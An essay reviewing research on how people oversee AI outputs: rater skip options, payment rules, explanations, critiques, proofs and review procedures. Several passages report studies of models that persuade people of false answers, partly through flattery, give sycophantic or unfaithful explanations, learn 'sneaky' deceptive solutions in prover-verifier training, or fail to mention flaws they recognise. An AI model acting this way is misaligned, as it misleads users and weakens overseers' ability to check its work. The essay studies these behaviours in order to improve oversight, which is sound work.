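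Companies have also hired more specialists, but they don't always have good reason to check carefully. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe writes that mathematicians on the platform Outlier earned $50 an hour for writing problems and $25 for reviewing other people's, although reviews made up half their assigned tasks.

Some specialists now write detailed criteria for good work instead of choosing between answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes AI companies paying professionals to do this in fields where software can't test answers. One worker, Katya (a pseudonym), joined a project in which hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and checklists. Each task took several hours.

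Checklists could reduce the need for guessing. A rater who knows no medicine can check whether an answer recommends the dose on the list, because someone who knows medicine has supplied it. She would still have to guess at an item such as "the reasoning is sound".

Most of these accounts come from dissatisfied workers, campaigners or journalists who sought them out. They show that some raters work under conditions that punish hesitation, but not how many do, how often they score answers they can't follow, or whether other companies let raters skip them.

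### Do "don't know" options help?

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer people a "no opinion" option. Supporters argue that people without an opinion will otherwise invent one. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

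In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) used nine experiments in three household surveys to argue against offering a "no opinion" option. People chose it more often when they had less education, put in little effort, had reached the later questions, or answered in secret rather than aloud. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. The researchers concluded that the option may discourage people from reporting views they hold.

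Both findings probably apply to raters in part. A rater who compares two tax answers without having studied tax resembles the people who gave views on the imaginary Act. She may also click "unsure" to avoid reading, especially if she is alone at home and on her two-hundredth comparison of the evening. But those surveys mostly asked for attitudes, which respondents can usually form by thinking a little longer. Most people can't work out in three minutes whether a drug interaction is dangerous, however hard they try. So a "don't know" option should be more useful for questions of fact than for questions of taste, as long as it doesn't become the easiest way to get paid.

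### Paying people to skip when unsure

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, proposed a payment rule to deal with this. Their starting point was that online workers usually earn in proportion to the number of tasks they complete, so they answer questions they aren't sure of. The rule mixes some test questions with known answers into the task, without telling the worker which they are. The employer chooses a threshold T, the confidence below which the worker ought to skip. Her bonus starts at a small sum, and on each test question:

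- a correct answer multiplies it by 1/T
- a skip leaves it unchanged
- a wrong answer sets it to zero

Suppose she expects a bonus of B from the other test questions and believes her answer to this one has a probability p of being right. If she skips, she keeps B. If she answers, she expects p × B/T, because a wrong answer leaves her with nothing. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than T. She doesn't know which questions are tests, so the same reasoning applies to every question.

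With T at 0.8, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25. A worker who is 60% confident expects 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 times her bonus if she answers, so she should skip. At 90% confidence, she expects 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times her bonus, so she should answer.

Wiping out the whole bonus for one mistake seems harsh, and a simpler rule also gives people a reason to skip. It adds up a full share for each correct test answer, a share of T for each skip and nothing for an error. With ten test questions, two options each and T at 0.8, the two rules pay these percentages of the maximum bonus on average:

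| What the worker does | Multiplying rule | Adding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything and is always right | 100% | 100% |
| Answers everything and is right 90% of the time | 35% | 90% |
| Skips everything | 11% | 80% |
| Guesses everything | 0.1% | 50% |

Under the adding rule, someone can skip every question unread and collect 80% of the bonus. The multiplying rule makes this much less attractive, though it still pays something. Shah and Zhou prove that it must, because if skipping everything paid nothing, an honest worker who knew none of the answers would have nothing to lose by guessing.

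They also prove that theirs is the only rule that gives workers the right incentives and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted test answers are all wrong. In the proof, a worker whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same bonus from answering as from skipping. If she gets one test question wrong and skips the rest, her bonus is zero. If she then answers one of the skipped questions, her expected bonus must still be zero. Since the bonus can't be negative, it must be zero even if that answer is right. Repeating this step for the other questions shows that a single error always reduces the bonus to zero.

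Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in nine experiments that included labelling images and transcribing speech. In each, 35 workers received a fixed sum per correct answer, and another 35 worked under the multiplying rule and could skip a question by choosing "I'm not sure". Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. Skipping left fewer answers to combine, but in the five multiple-choice experiments, majority votes were still more accurate in most cases, and the error often fell by half or more. The total cost was similar or lower. Shah and Zhou call these results preliminary because workers can't be expected to fully understand a payment rule after a few minutes.

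A worker also has to know how confident she ought to be. Dissanayake and colleagues found high confidence after 79% of missed defects. A worker who is overconfident in this way will answer when she should skip, and she can learn this only by losing bonuses. If she feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time, she expects answering to raise her bonus by 12.5%, when on average it lowers it by 25%.

The multiplying rule is also risky for workers. Someone who answers all ten test questions, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, loses the whole bonus about two times in three. Shah and Zhou reply that people do so many small tasks that their earnings soon average out, and they extend the rule to people who dislike risk. But a rater who needs the money now may not want to wait for her earnings to average out, and she can lose her bonus despite answering correctly if one of the employer's test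 answers is wrong.

The rule also requires questions with definite answers. An employer could use it for "Which answer gives the correct dose?" if a pharmacist had settled some of the cases in advance, but not for "Which reply is kinder?"

### Where skipped tasks and notes go

Letting raters skip answers they can't judge improves the remaining ratings, but it leaves the skipped answers unjudged. If every rater skips the cardiology questions and no cardiologist sees them, the reward model has to score cardiology answers using what it learned from other topics. If raters preferred confident prose on those topics, the reward model will score confident cardiology answers higher too.

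Skips are most useful when they move a task to somebody else, as the Gemini contractor assumed they did. Shah and Zhou suggest using the pattern of skips to find difficult questions and pass them to an expert or to more workers. But there may be nobody to pass some questions to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may find some AI behaviour too difficult to evaluate, which is one reason for research into AI-written critiques that help raters.

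Notes could replace skips and preserve more information, as long as someone acts on them. In the heart medication example, 80% of ratings came from people who couldn't follow the answers. A developer who read their notes could give each of those ratings a quarter of the usual weight. The correct answer would then win 60% of the weighted vote, the same as if three quarters of those raters had skipped. The developer could still use their comments on layout and tone.

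A developer who doesn't read the notes has only the original 42%. Wu observes that rating platforms collect a simple choice between two answers, and that standard RLHF has no step for correcting those choices afterwards. A typed comment has no effect on such a system unless someone arranges to turn it into data. A tick box for "outside my knowledge" would do this automatically. In its statement, Google defended the ratings but did not mention what happened to the notes.

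## Asking the model to explain itself

Raters who score a model's answers usually can't ask it about them, but most other overseers can. A developer who doesn't understand a function can ask the model about it and get a reply in seconds, without taking up a colleague's time or letting anyone see that she was lost. The reply may settle her doubt because the function is right, or because models are good at producing explanations, even for things that are wrong.

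### When an answer only ends the doubt

Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are right. If a reviewer asks about a correct one, she gets a satisfying explanation 95% of the time. If she asks about a wrong one, she gets a satisfying explanation with probability b. Once she is satisfied, the chance that the output is right is:

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × b)

If b is also 95%, the result is 90%, the same as where she started, although she probably feels surer. If b is 50%, the result is 94%, and if b is 5%, it is 99%. So the value of asking depends on how often the model could have satisfied her about something false, which she can't learn from one satisfying explanation.

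Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that a short conversation can greatly raise confidence without improving accuracy. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for on each question and allowed it to use false information. The students knew only that the advisor "may not always be correct". After each conversation, they answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

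The last conversation concerned a question the student had been unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's answer. It defended the right answer about half the time. The students' average confidence rose from 21% before these conversations to 76% afterwards, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

Students whose advisor had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still adopted its answer 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues would expect about 40% if unsure people switched at random. In a later experiment without feedback, people relied on consistently wrong advisors about as much as on consistently right ones. Conversations with the advisor persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer, so being able to talk to it did not protect them.

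An ordinary assistant is not instructed to defend falsehoods and will sometimes admit a mistake when asked, so the experiment exaggerates how often questioning a model would backfire. The experiment more closely resembles the case that should worry an overseer most, in which a model makes a mistake and argues for it fluently. The students could not tell why their advisor was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

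### Two questions about the same code

Some questions make a false reassurance harder to give. Suppose a shop's website uses this Python function to average customers' ratings out of five:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    total = 0
    for r in ratings:
        total += r or 0
    return total / len(ratings)
```

A customer who bought the item but didn't rate it appears in the list as `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The reviewer doesn't know what `r or 0` does.

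She could ask, "Can you check this?" The model might reply that the function will crash if the list is empty, and offer a fix. That is true, and it sounds like the result of a careful check. A strong model may also notice the more serious problem, but if it doesn't, she can't tell from its reply. Several participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study made general requests like this and then submitted defective code.

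She could instead ask, "What does this return for `[5, None, 5]`, step by step?" The answer is 3.33, because the code counts the missing rating as zero and still divides by three. Both customers who rated the item gave it five stars, so she expected 5. She can see the error without knowing anything about `or`. If the model wrongly answers 5, she can find out by running the function.

The specific question works because she knew what the answer should be before she asked and can check it without relying on the model. It takes a little more effort, since she has to think of a case that might go wrong. People who understand the purpose of the code but not its details can often do that.

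A question can also give away the answer the reviewer hopes for. If she asks, "This leaves out missing ratings, doesn't it?", the model may just agree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a test in which models answered a question and were then challenged with a wrong answer in a follow-up message. The challenge could lead a model to adopt the wrong answer, though how often varied between models. So when a model backs down, the reviewer learns little about whether its original answer was wrong. She would learn more by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her suspicion.

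A reviewer who asks a model why it wrote code a certain way may get a sensible justification that had no part in producing the code. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models explained answers that a hint had influenced. Reasoning models reported relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Asking what the code does is more reliable than asking for the model's reasons.

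### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers were asking whether explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, was an influential study with disappointing results. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions.

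On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% of the time when they also saw its explanation of that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or logic questions either. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so average accuracy stayed about the same. The book reviews did not show this pattern, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves.

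The logic questions most resemble current use, because chatbots now write plausible arguments for any answer, right or wrong, when asked. No AI system at the time could write a decent explanation for these questions, so one of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

To account for such results, Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer. They compared 29 earlier results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but so did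 pairs in which the person saw no explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were available, so this is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

Finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but checking a route someone else has drawn only requires following the line. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 340 people and a simulated AI that picked the correct exit 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the AI's choice of exit, and half also saw its route, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

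In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. In a further study, describing the route in words ("left, up, right, up") did not reduce overreliance. The words contained the same information, but people had to trace them onto the maze themselves. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many explanations fail because checking them takes almost as much effort as doing the original task.

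For a reviewer, the test case `[5, None, 5]` works like the drawn route, while three paragraphs on the function's design are more like the directions in words. The comparison has limits because few mistakes in a maze route can go unnoticed, whereas running the function on one list can reveal an error without ruling out others.

### Explanations that stop people asking

Studies of chatbots have found a similar pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also asked people whether they would ask a follow-up question, which most studies leave out. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies came from systems based on GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

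| What came with the answer | Would ask a follow-up, answer right | Would ask a follow-up, answer wrong | People's accuracy, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 65% | 22% |
| Explanation | 28% | 28% | 17% |
| Sources | 34% | 47% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 13% | 26% | 23% |

An explanation more than halved the share of people who would ask a follow-up question, whether or not the answer was right. Sources also reduced that share, but by less when the answer was wrong. Only about a quarter of people clicked on a source. Some of them found that it contradicted Theta, and many wrote that in such cases they had gone with the source.

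These are people's statements about what they would do, since they could not ask Theta anything. The accuracy figures are low partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong without help. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, so links to invented or irrelevant pages might only make a wrong answer seem credible. But the experiment distinguishes explanations that satisfy people from evidence that helps them notice errors, and current chatbots provide explanations far more freely than such evidence.

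Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's replies included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. This protection may weaken as models improve, because better models should make fewer mistakes that a reader can find by comparing two sentences.

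Missing steps in an AI's reasoning are much harder to notice than contradictions or invented details, according to Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). The researchers showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's explanation. They had edited some of the explanations to leave out an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 69% of the contradictory explanations, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses.

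All of these people had just been asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Few chatbot users are asked that, and an overseer who reads an explanation without the question in mind would presumably miss more errors. Because the text doesn't show what was omitted, she might do better to ask what the explanation leaves out, or which cases the code does not handle.

### Do people who ask for explanations understand more?

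An explanation that fails to reveal an error can still teach the reader something that helps her with the next output. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

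The group with the assistant did worse on the quiz and was not significantly faster. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the average scores as roughly 50% with AI and 65% without. Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
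| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Asked only for code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Asked again and again for debugging or checks | 4 | 24% |

The seven people who asked only conceptual questions, such as how Trio handles tasks that run together, did about as well as the programmers who had no AI. These seven also wrote the code themselves and fixed their own errors, so their questions may explain only part of this result. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix or confirm their code, mostly with questions like "Can you check this?", had the lowest scores and took the longest.

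The experiment does not establish that how people used AI affected how much they retained, though Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the study that it "influenced" retention. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to have the assistant or not, but each person chose how to use it. Curious or able programmers may ask more conceptual questions and also do better on quizzes. The groups are also tiny, so one low quiz score could change any of these averages considerably. A stronger test would randomly assign half of the participants to ask for an explanation of any code they had not written.

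Of the 25 people whose use of the assistant was recorded, 21 asked for at least one explanation, but few of the students using a coding agent in Balepur and colleagues' study did. Part of the difference may come from the tool, since people using a chat assistant have to put the code into the program themselves, while an agent can finish before its user thinks of a question. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people would learn even less from an agent.

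### Behaviour that invites or discourages questions

How a model writes may affect how much overseers question it. In Park and colleagues' experiment, explanations with phrases such as "it is evident that" led people to report fewer errors than neutral wording did. The effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 38% in the chance of reporting an error. People did not agree more with the confident explanations or say they trusted the AI more. They seem to have examined the reasoning less without finding it more convincing, so a survey of users' trust would have missed the effect.

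If confident wording discourages scrutiny, stating uncertainty might encourage it. Kim and colleagues report that in earlier studies, some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people and others did not. This may be because people need to know which part of an answer to doubt. A developer can act on "I haven't tested this with missing ratings", but a warning under every reply that AI can make mistakes doesn't help her choose between replies.

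Agreement and flattery also discourage questions. Jones and colleagues analysed the conversations in their experiments and found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A developer who is told that their faulty design is excellent has little reason to ask what could go wrong.

Longer answers can make checking harder while leaving people more satisfied. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people favour longer, more detailed explanations. But the users interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the reasoning that models write before answering was too long and repetitive, and that they lost track when a model corrected itself halfway through. Some gave up on the text and looked things up in a browser.

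A model can also ask the user a question. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically sound. For some, an AI system explained what was wrong with a flawed statement, and for others it turned the same point into a question. People who received questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who received explanations or no help. But the AI in this study was always right, and the statements contained everything people needed to judge them. A question about a drug dose won't help someone who has no way of finding out the correct dose.

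AI companies have published rules on some of this behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to express no more or less confidence than they have, and to say when they don't know something. It also asks them to keep their work legible to people, and warns that a model that works very quickly may need to take active steps to make oversight possible. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to avoid flattery and to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. They rank giving no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident one. They say more about clear writing than about whether an overseer can check the work. These documents set out what the companies want but don't show how often the models comply.

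### Could approval train models to discourage questions?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that poor oversight may reinforce itself. In their account, overseeing agents wears down people's attention and skill, and tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers then treat approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which give the next overseer even less reason to ask questions.

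Their position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The claim that smooth explanations reduce scrutiny is well supported by Kim and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, though their participants read only a few answers and had no reason to be exhausted. The evidence that using AI erodes skill is thinner. Shen and Tamkin found that people using AI learned less about something new in a single session, but they did not test whether experienced reviewers lose abilities they already had.

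Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim about training, because their models became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. Chandna and colleagues' reply suggests a way out of the loop, since accuracy improved once training used the information needed to judge the answers. Developers can also reward a coding agent for passing tests rather than for getting a tired person's approval. The loop is therefore most likely to develop when only people can judge the work and developers rely on their approval alone. Mitchell and colleagues don't identify a company where this has happened.

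Researchers could look for the loop directly by planting the same kinds of mistake in plans from successive versions of an agent and recording how often reviewers ask about them. If reviewers with similar training asked less about the later versions' mistakes and approved more of them, that would suggest the loop exists.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for workplaces, arguing that "a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing". That claim is too strong, because Kim and colleagues' participants reasonably had fewer follow-up questions about right answers when they could see sources. A fall in questions is worrying only if people also ask less about wrong outputs.

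The paper also expresses doubt that better explanations are enough, because people need attention and skill to use them. The maze experiments partly address this concern, since a drawn route reduced the amount of attention people needed.

### Training models to write work that people can check

Developers can train models to produce outputs that are easier to follow, instead of relying on overseers to ask good questions. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school-level maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model learned to write solutions in two roles. It earned rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers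 repeated the process so that the verifier learned from the wrong solutions it had accepted.

As training went on, people with little time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had used only the small model as a judge. By contrast, training a model only for correctness made its solutions harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in assessing them. The helpful solutions were easier to assess but less often correct than those of a model trained only for correctness.

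People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the process that made the model clearer when it was helping also made it better at deceiving. Kirchner and colleagues could always tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones because they had the answers to the problems. It is uncertain how well the method would work for a legal opinion or a company's strategy, where a developer often can't tell which solutions are correct.

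Another approach gives the overseer a critique along with the output. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The study also found signs that models could recognise flaws they did not mention. An overseer should therefore be careful about treating a short critique as evidence that the output is sound.

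*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) did the same for code. Judges preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. These models are several generations old, and current ones probably miss less, but dividing the work between person and model is still useful.

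A critique can give an overseer a specific question she hadn't thought of. From "This counts missing ratings as zero," the shop's reviewer learns exactly what to test. But if the critique is as technical as the code, she can't follow either one and has no way to choose between them. She might then ask the critic for an example that makes the function fail, and run it.

### Proofs that software has checked

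Mathematics can go furthest in replacing trust with checking. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a form that a small, well-tested program can check step by step. The program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however persuasively it is written. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 included Lean proofs for many, but not all, of its AI-written results. Mathematicians can leave the steps of the Lean proofs to the checker, but for the other results they have to follow the argument themselves or take it on trust.

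Even with a Lean proof, someone has to judge whether the theorem means what its author claims. Fermat stated that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Suppose an AI system writes this theorem in Lean but types a remainder of 0 instead of 1. No prime number is divisible by 4, so the new theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers. A line or two is enough to prove it, and the checker will accept the proof.

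The same thing can happen with software. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a requirement that its output be in alphabetical order. A proof that the program meets this requirement would be valid but useless to someone who wanted to sort their customers' names.

Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof, because a three-line theorem may have a proof many thousands of lines long. But it can be hard in advanced mathematics, where the three lines depend on definitions that few people know well, and one of those definitions may contain a mistake. A model's plain English explanation of the statement might describe what the author meant to write rather than what is in the Lean code. A reviewer could instead ask for an example of a number to which the theorem applies. For Fermat's theorem, the model could offer 13, which she could check by dividing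 it by 4, but the mistyped version applies to no number.

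## Review procedures that prompt or require questions

A reviewer may know what to ask a model and still approve its work without asking. Her employer can make the question part of the review, so that asking no longer depends on her mood or on how many changes are waiting. Such practices target different steps between noticing confusion and acting on it, and researchers have judged them by different outcomes.

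| Practice | Step it mainly acts on | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Noticing | Wrong AI answers accepted, users' opinions |
| Holding people accountable | Deciding to ask | Checking, errors |
| Describing the AI as an employee | Deciding to ask | Errors found, requests for a second review |
| Appointing someone to object | Deciding to ask | Quality of group decisions |
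| Requiring a statement of what the reviewer did not follow | Noticing, deciding to ask | No direct test |
| Planting errors | Noticing | Errors found |
| Examining people on the work | Every step before approval | No direct test |

None of this research counts how often people questioned outputs they had not understood. The requests for a second review come closest.

Some studies of review design measure only attitudes. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, people overseeing an AI grader often tried to check every test, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about other approaches, such as looking for borderline cases or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. They then made paper mock-ups of the interface they wanted. However, an overseer who concentrates on the enjoyable tests will probably avoid the ones she can't follow.

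### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept an AI answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on a task about replacing ingredients in meals. Some people had to make their own choice before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

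Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that picks its review software by asking staff which version they like could therefore pick the one that helps least. On average, the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need prompting the least.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI explanations by giving people only part of the explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. The paper reported less overreliance.

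Both experiments concern wrong answers that people accepted, and neither shows whether people asked more questions. The participants could also form some opinion of their own about the task, whereas a reviewer who can't read the code has no first answer to commit to. If the form requires one, she will guess, and she might then defend her guess.

A prediction step would suit a reviewer who does not understand the code better if it accepted "I can't tell" as an answer. For example, before showing the AI's summary of a code change, the software could ask her what one function will return for a particular input. If she has no idea, she learns what she doesn't understand while she can still ask about it. The experiments did not test this extension. At two minutes a change, a reviewer with forty changes would spend 80 minutes on predictions, so an employer would probably have to reserve the step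 for risky changes.

### Accountable for what?

The evidence that accountability makes people check automation more is weaker than summaries usually suggest. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Holding some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may only show that careful pilots feel more accountable.

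Imposed accountability did work in a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). People using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. By that standard, many reviewers are accountable for the wrong thing, such as speed when a company tracks how fast they clear their queues.

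*Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a hiring experiment in which stressing responsibility had no effect. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment in *Check the box!*. The 93 participants used a dashboard to choose between job applicants. For each applicant, it showed a computed suitability score, facts about education, abilities and personality, and a conversation with a chatbot. Participants had to open more detailed pages to verify the score.

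Telling some participants that they were responsible for the final decision, even with an AI tool to help them, did not improve their choices. Information about the system's error rates and built-in biases led people to choose suitable candidates more often, according to Spichak. Breaking the single score into ratings on several factors also helped.

With 93 people split among several groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But the difference has a plausible explanation: a warning about a known bias gives a recruiter something to look for, while telling her she is responsible doesn't help her find where the score might be wrong, and nobody was going to ask her to justify it. Accountability can also make decisions worse, as when workers in Almog's study turned down good advice because an evaluator could see how often they took it.

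### When the AI has a name and a manager

Some companies now give AI agents job titles. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Most of the researchers work for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong at that manager's organisation, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

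Wiles and colleagues then tested whether the label changes how managers review. Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. A third of the managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same under all three labels.

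Across the 813 managers analysed, the label made no significant difference to the main results. It did matter to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
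| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the label to the average for the AI tool. An overall accuracy score, which also penalizes the manager for false alarms, fell by 16%. The "human employee" label produced no such decline, so calling the author an employee was not enough to cause it.

When asking for a second review carried no penalty, almost everyone wanted one, so the researchers attached stakes to it. A manager who asked for a second review gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she did not ask, her tickets stayed the same. She should therefore have asked whenever she thought it more likely than not that she had missed most of the errors.

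In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026, Fortune), Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, describes the extra requests as "passing the buck", which makes work for somebody else. The managers found fewer errors themselves and accepted less responsibility, which supports his view. But the typical manager in this group had missed about two-thirds of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision.

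Wiles and colleagues also checked whether managers asked when their results called for it. With the "AI employee" label, the decision whether to ask matched the manager's actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. Asking more often could produce most of this increase, even without better judgement. Suppose 80% of these managers had missed more than half of the errors, so asking was the right decision for them. If the share of managers who ask rises from 50% to 72%, but who asks is random, the share making the right decision rises from 50% to 63%. The managers' decisions also matched their own opinion of their performance no better with the label than without it, so there is little sign that the label made them more aware of what they had missed.

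A rough calculation suggests what an organisation would gain. Assume that a colleague who does the second review finds 37% of whatever errors are left:

- with the "AI tool" label, the two people together find 37% + 50% × 63% × 37% = 49% of the errors
- with the "AI employee" label, they find 30% + 72% × 70% × 37% = 49%

The organisation pays for 22 more reviews per hundred managers, and these make up for the errors the first manager no longer catches. If the label also makes the colleague less careful, so that she too finds 30%, the pair's total drops to 45%.

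On this evidence, the managers mostly passed the checking to someone else. Their requests for a second review were reasonable given how badly they had done, but managers who had done the checking themselves would have had less need to ask. A colleague who receives only a bare request also doesn't know what to look at. A note such as "I can't see why the travel budget doubled" would be more useful, and an employer could require that kind of detail before anyone passes a document on. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who answers for each agent and setting review standards so that escalation doesn't replace the first reviewer's own effort, but they did not test either measure.

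These findings come from a small group of managers. If managers with AI agents on their company's org chart were as common in the experiment as in the survey, there were about 190 of them, divided among three labels. The researchers also did not randomly assign companies to put AI on their charts. Companies that do so are larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although company size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not produce the same pattern when the researchers examined them separately. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says that managers identified 18% fewer errors with the employee label but does not mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup, and neither does Rogelberg. This experiment gives a company that has never put an AI agent on an org chart no reason to expect its managers to review worse if someone calls the software a colleague.

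### Appointed objectors

An organisation can also give one person the job of arguing against approval. This should make asking questions less embarrassing for her, because asking them is her job and doesn't reveal that she is lost. In a group where everyone is confused and nobody says so, one such person might be enough to start a discussion.

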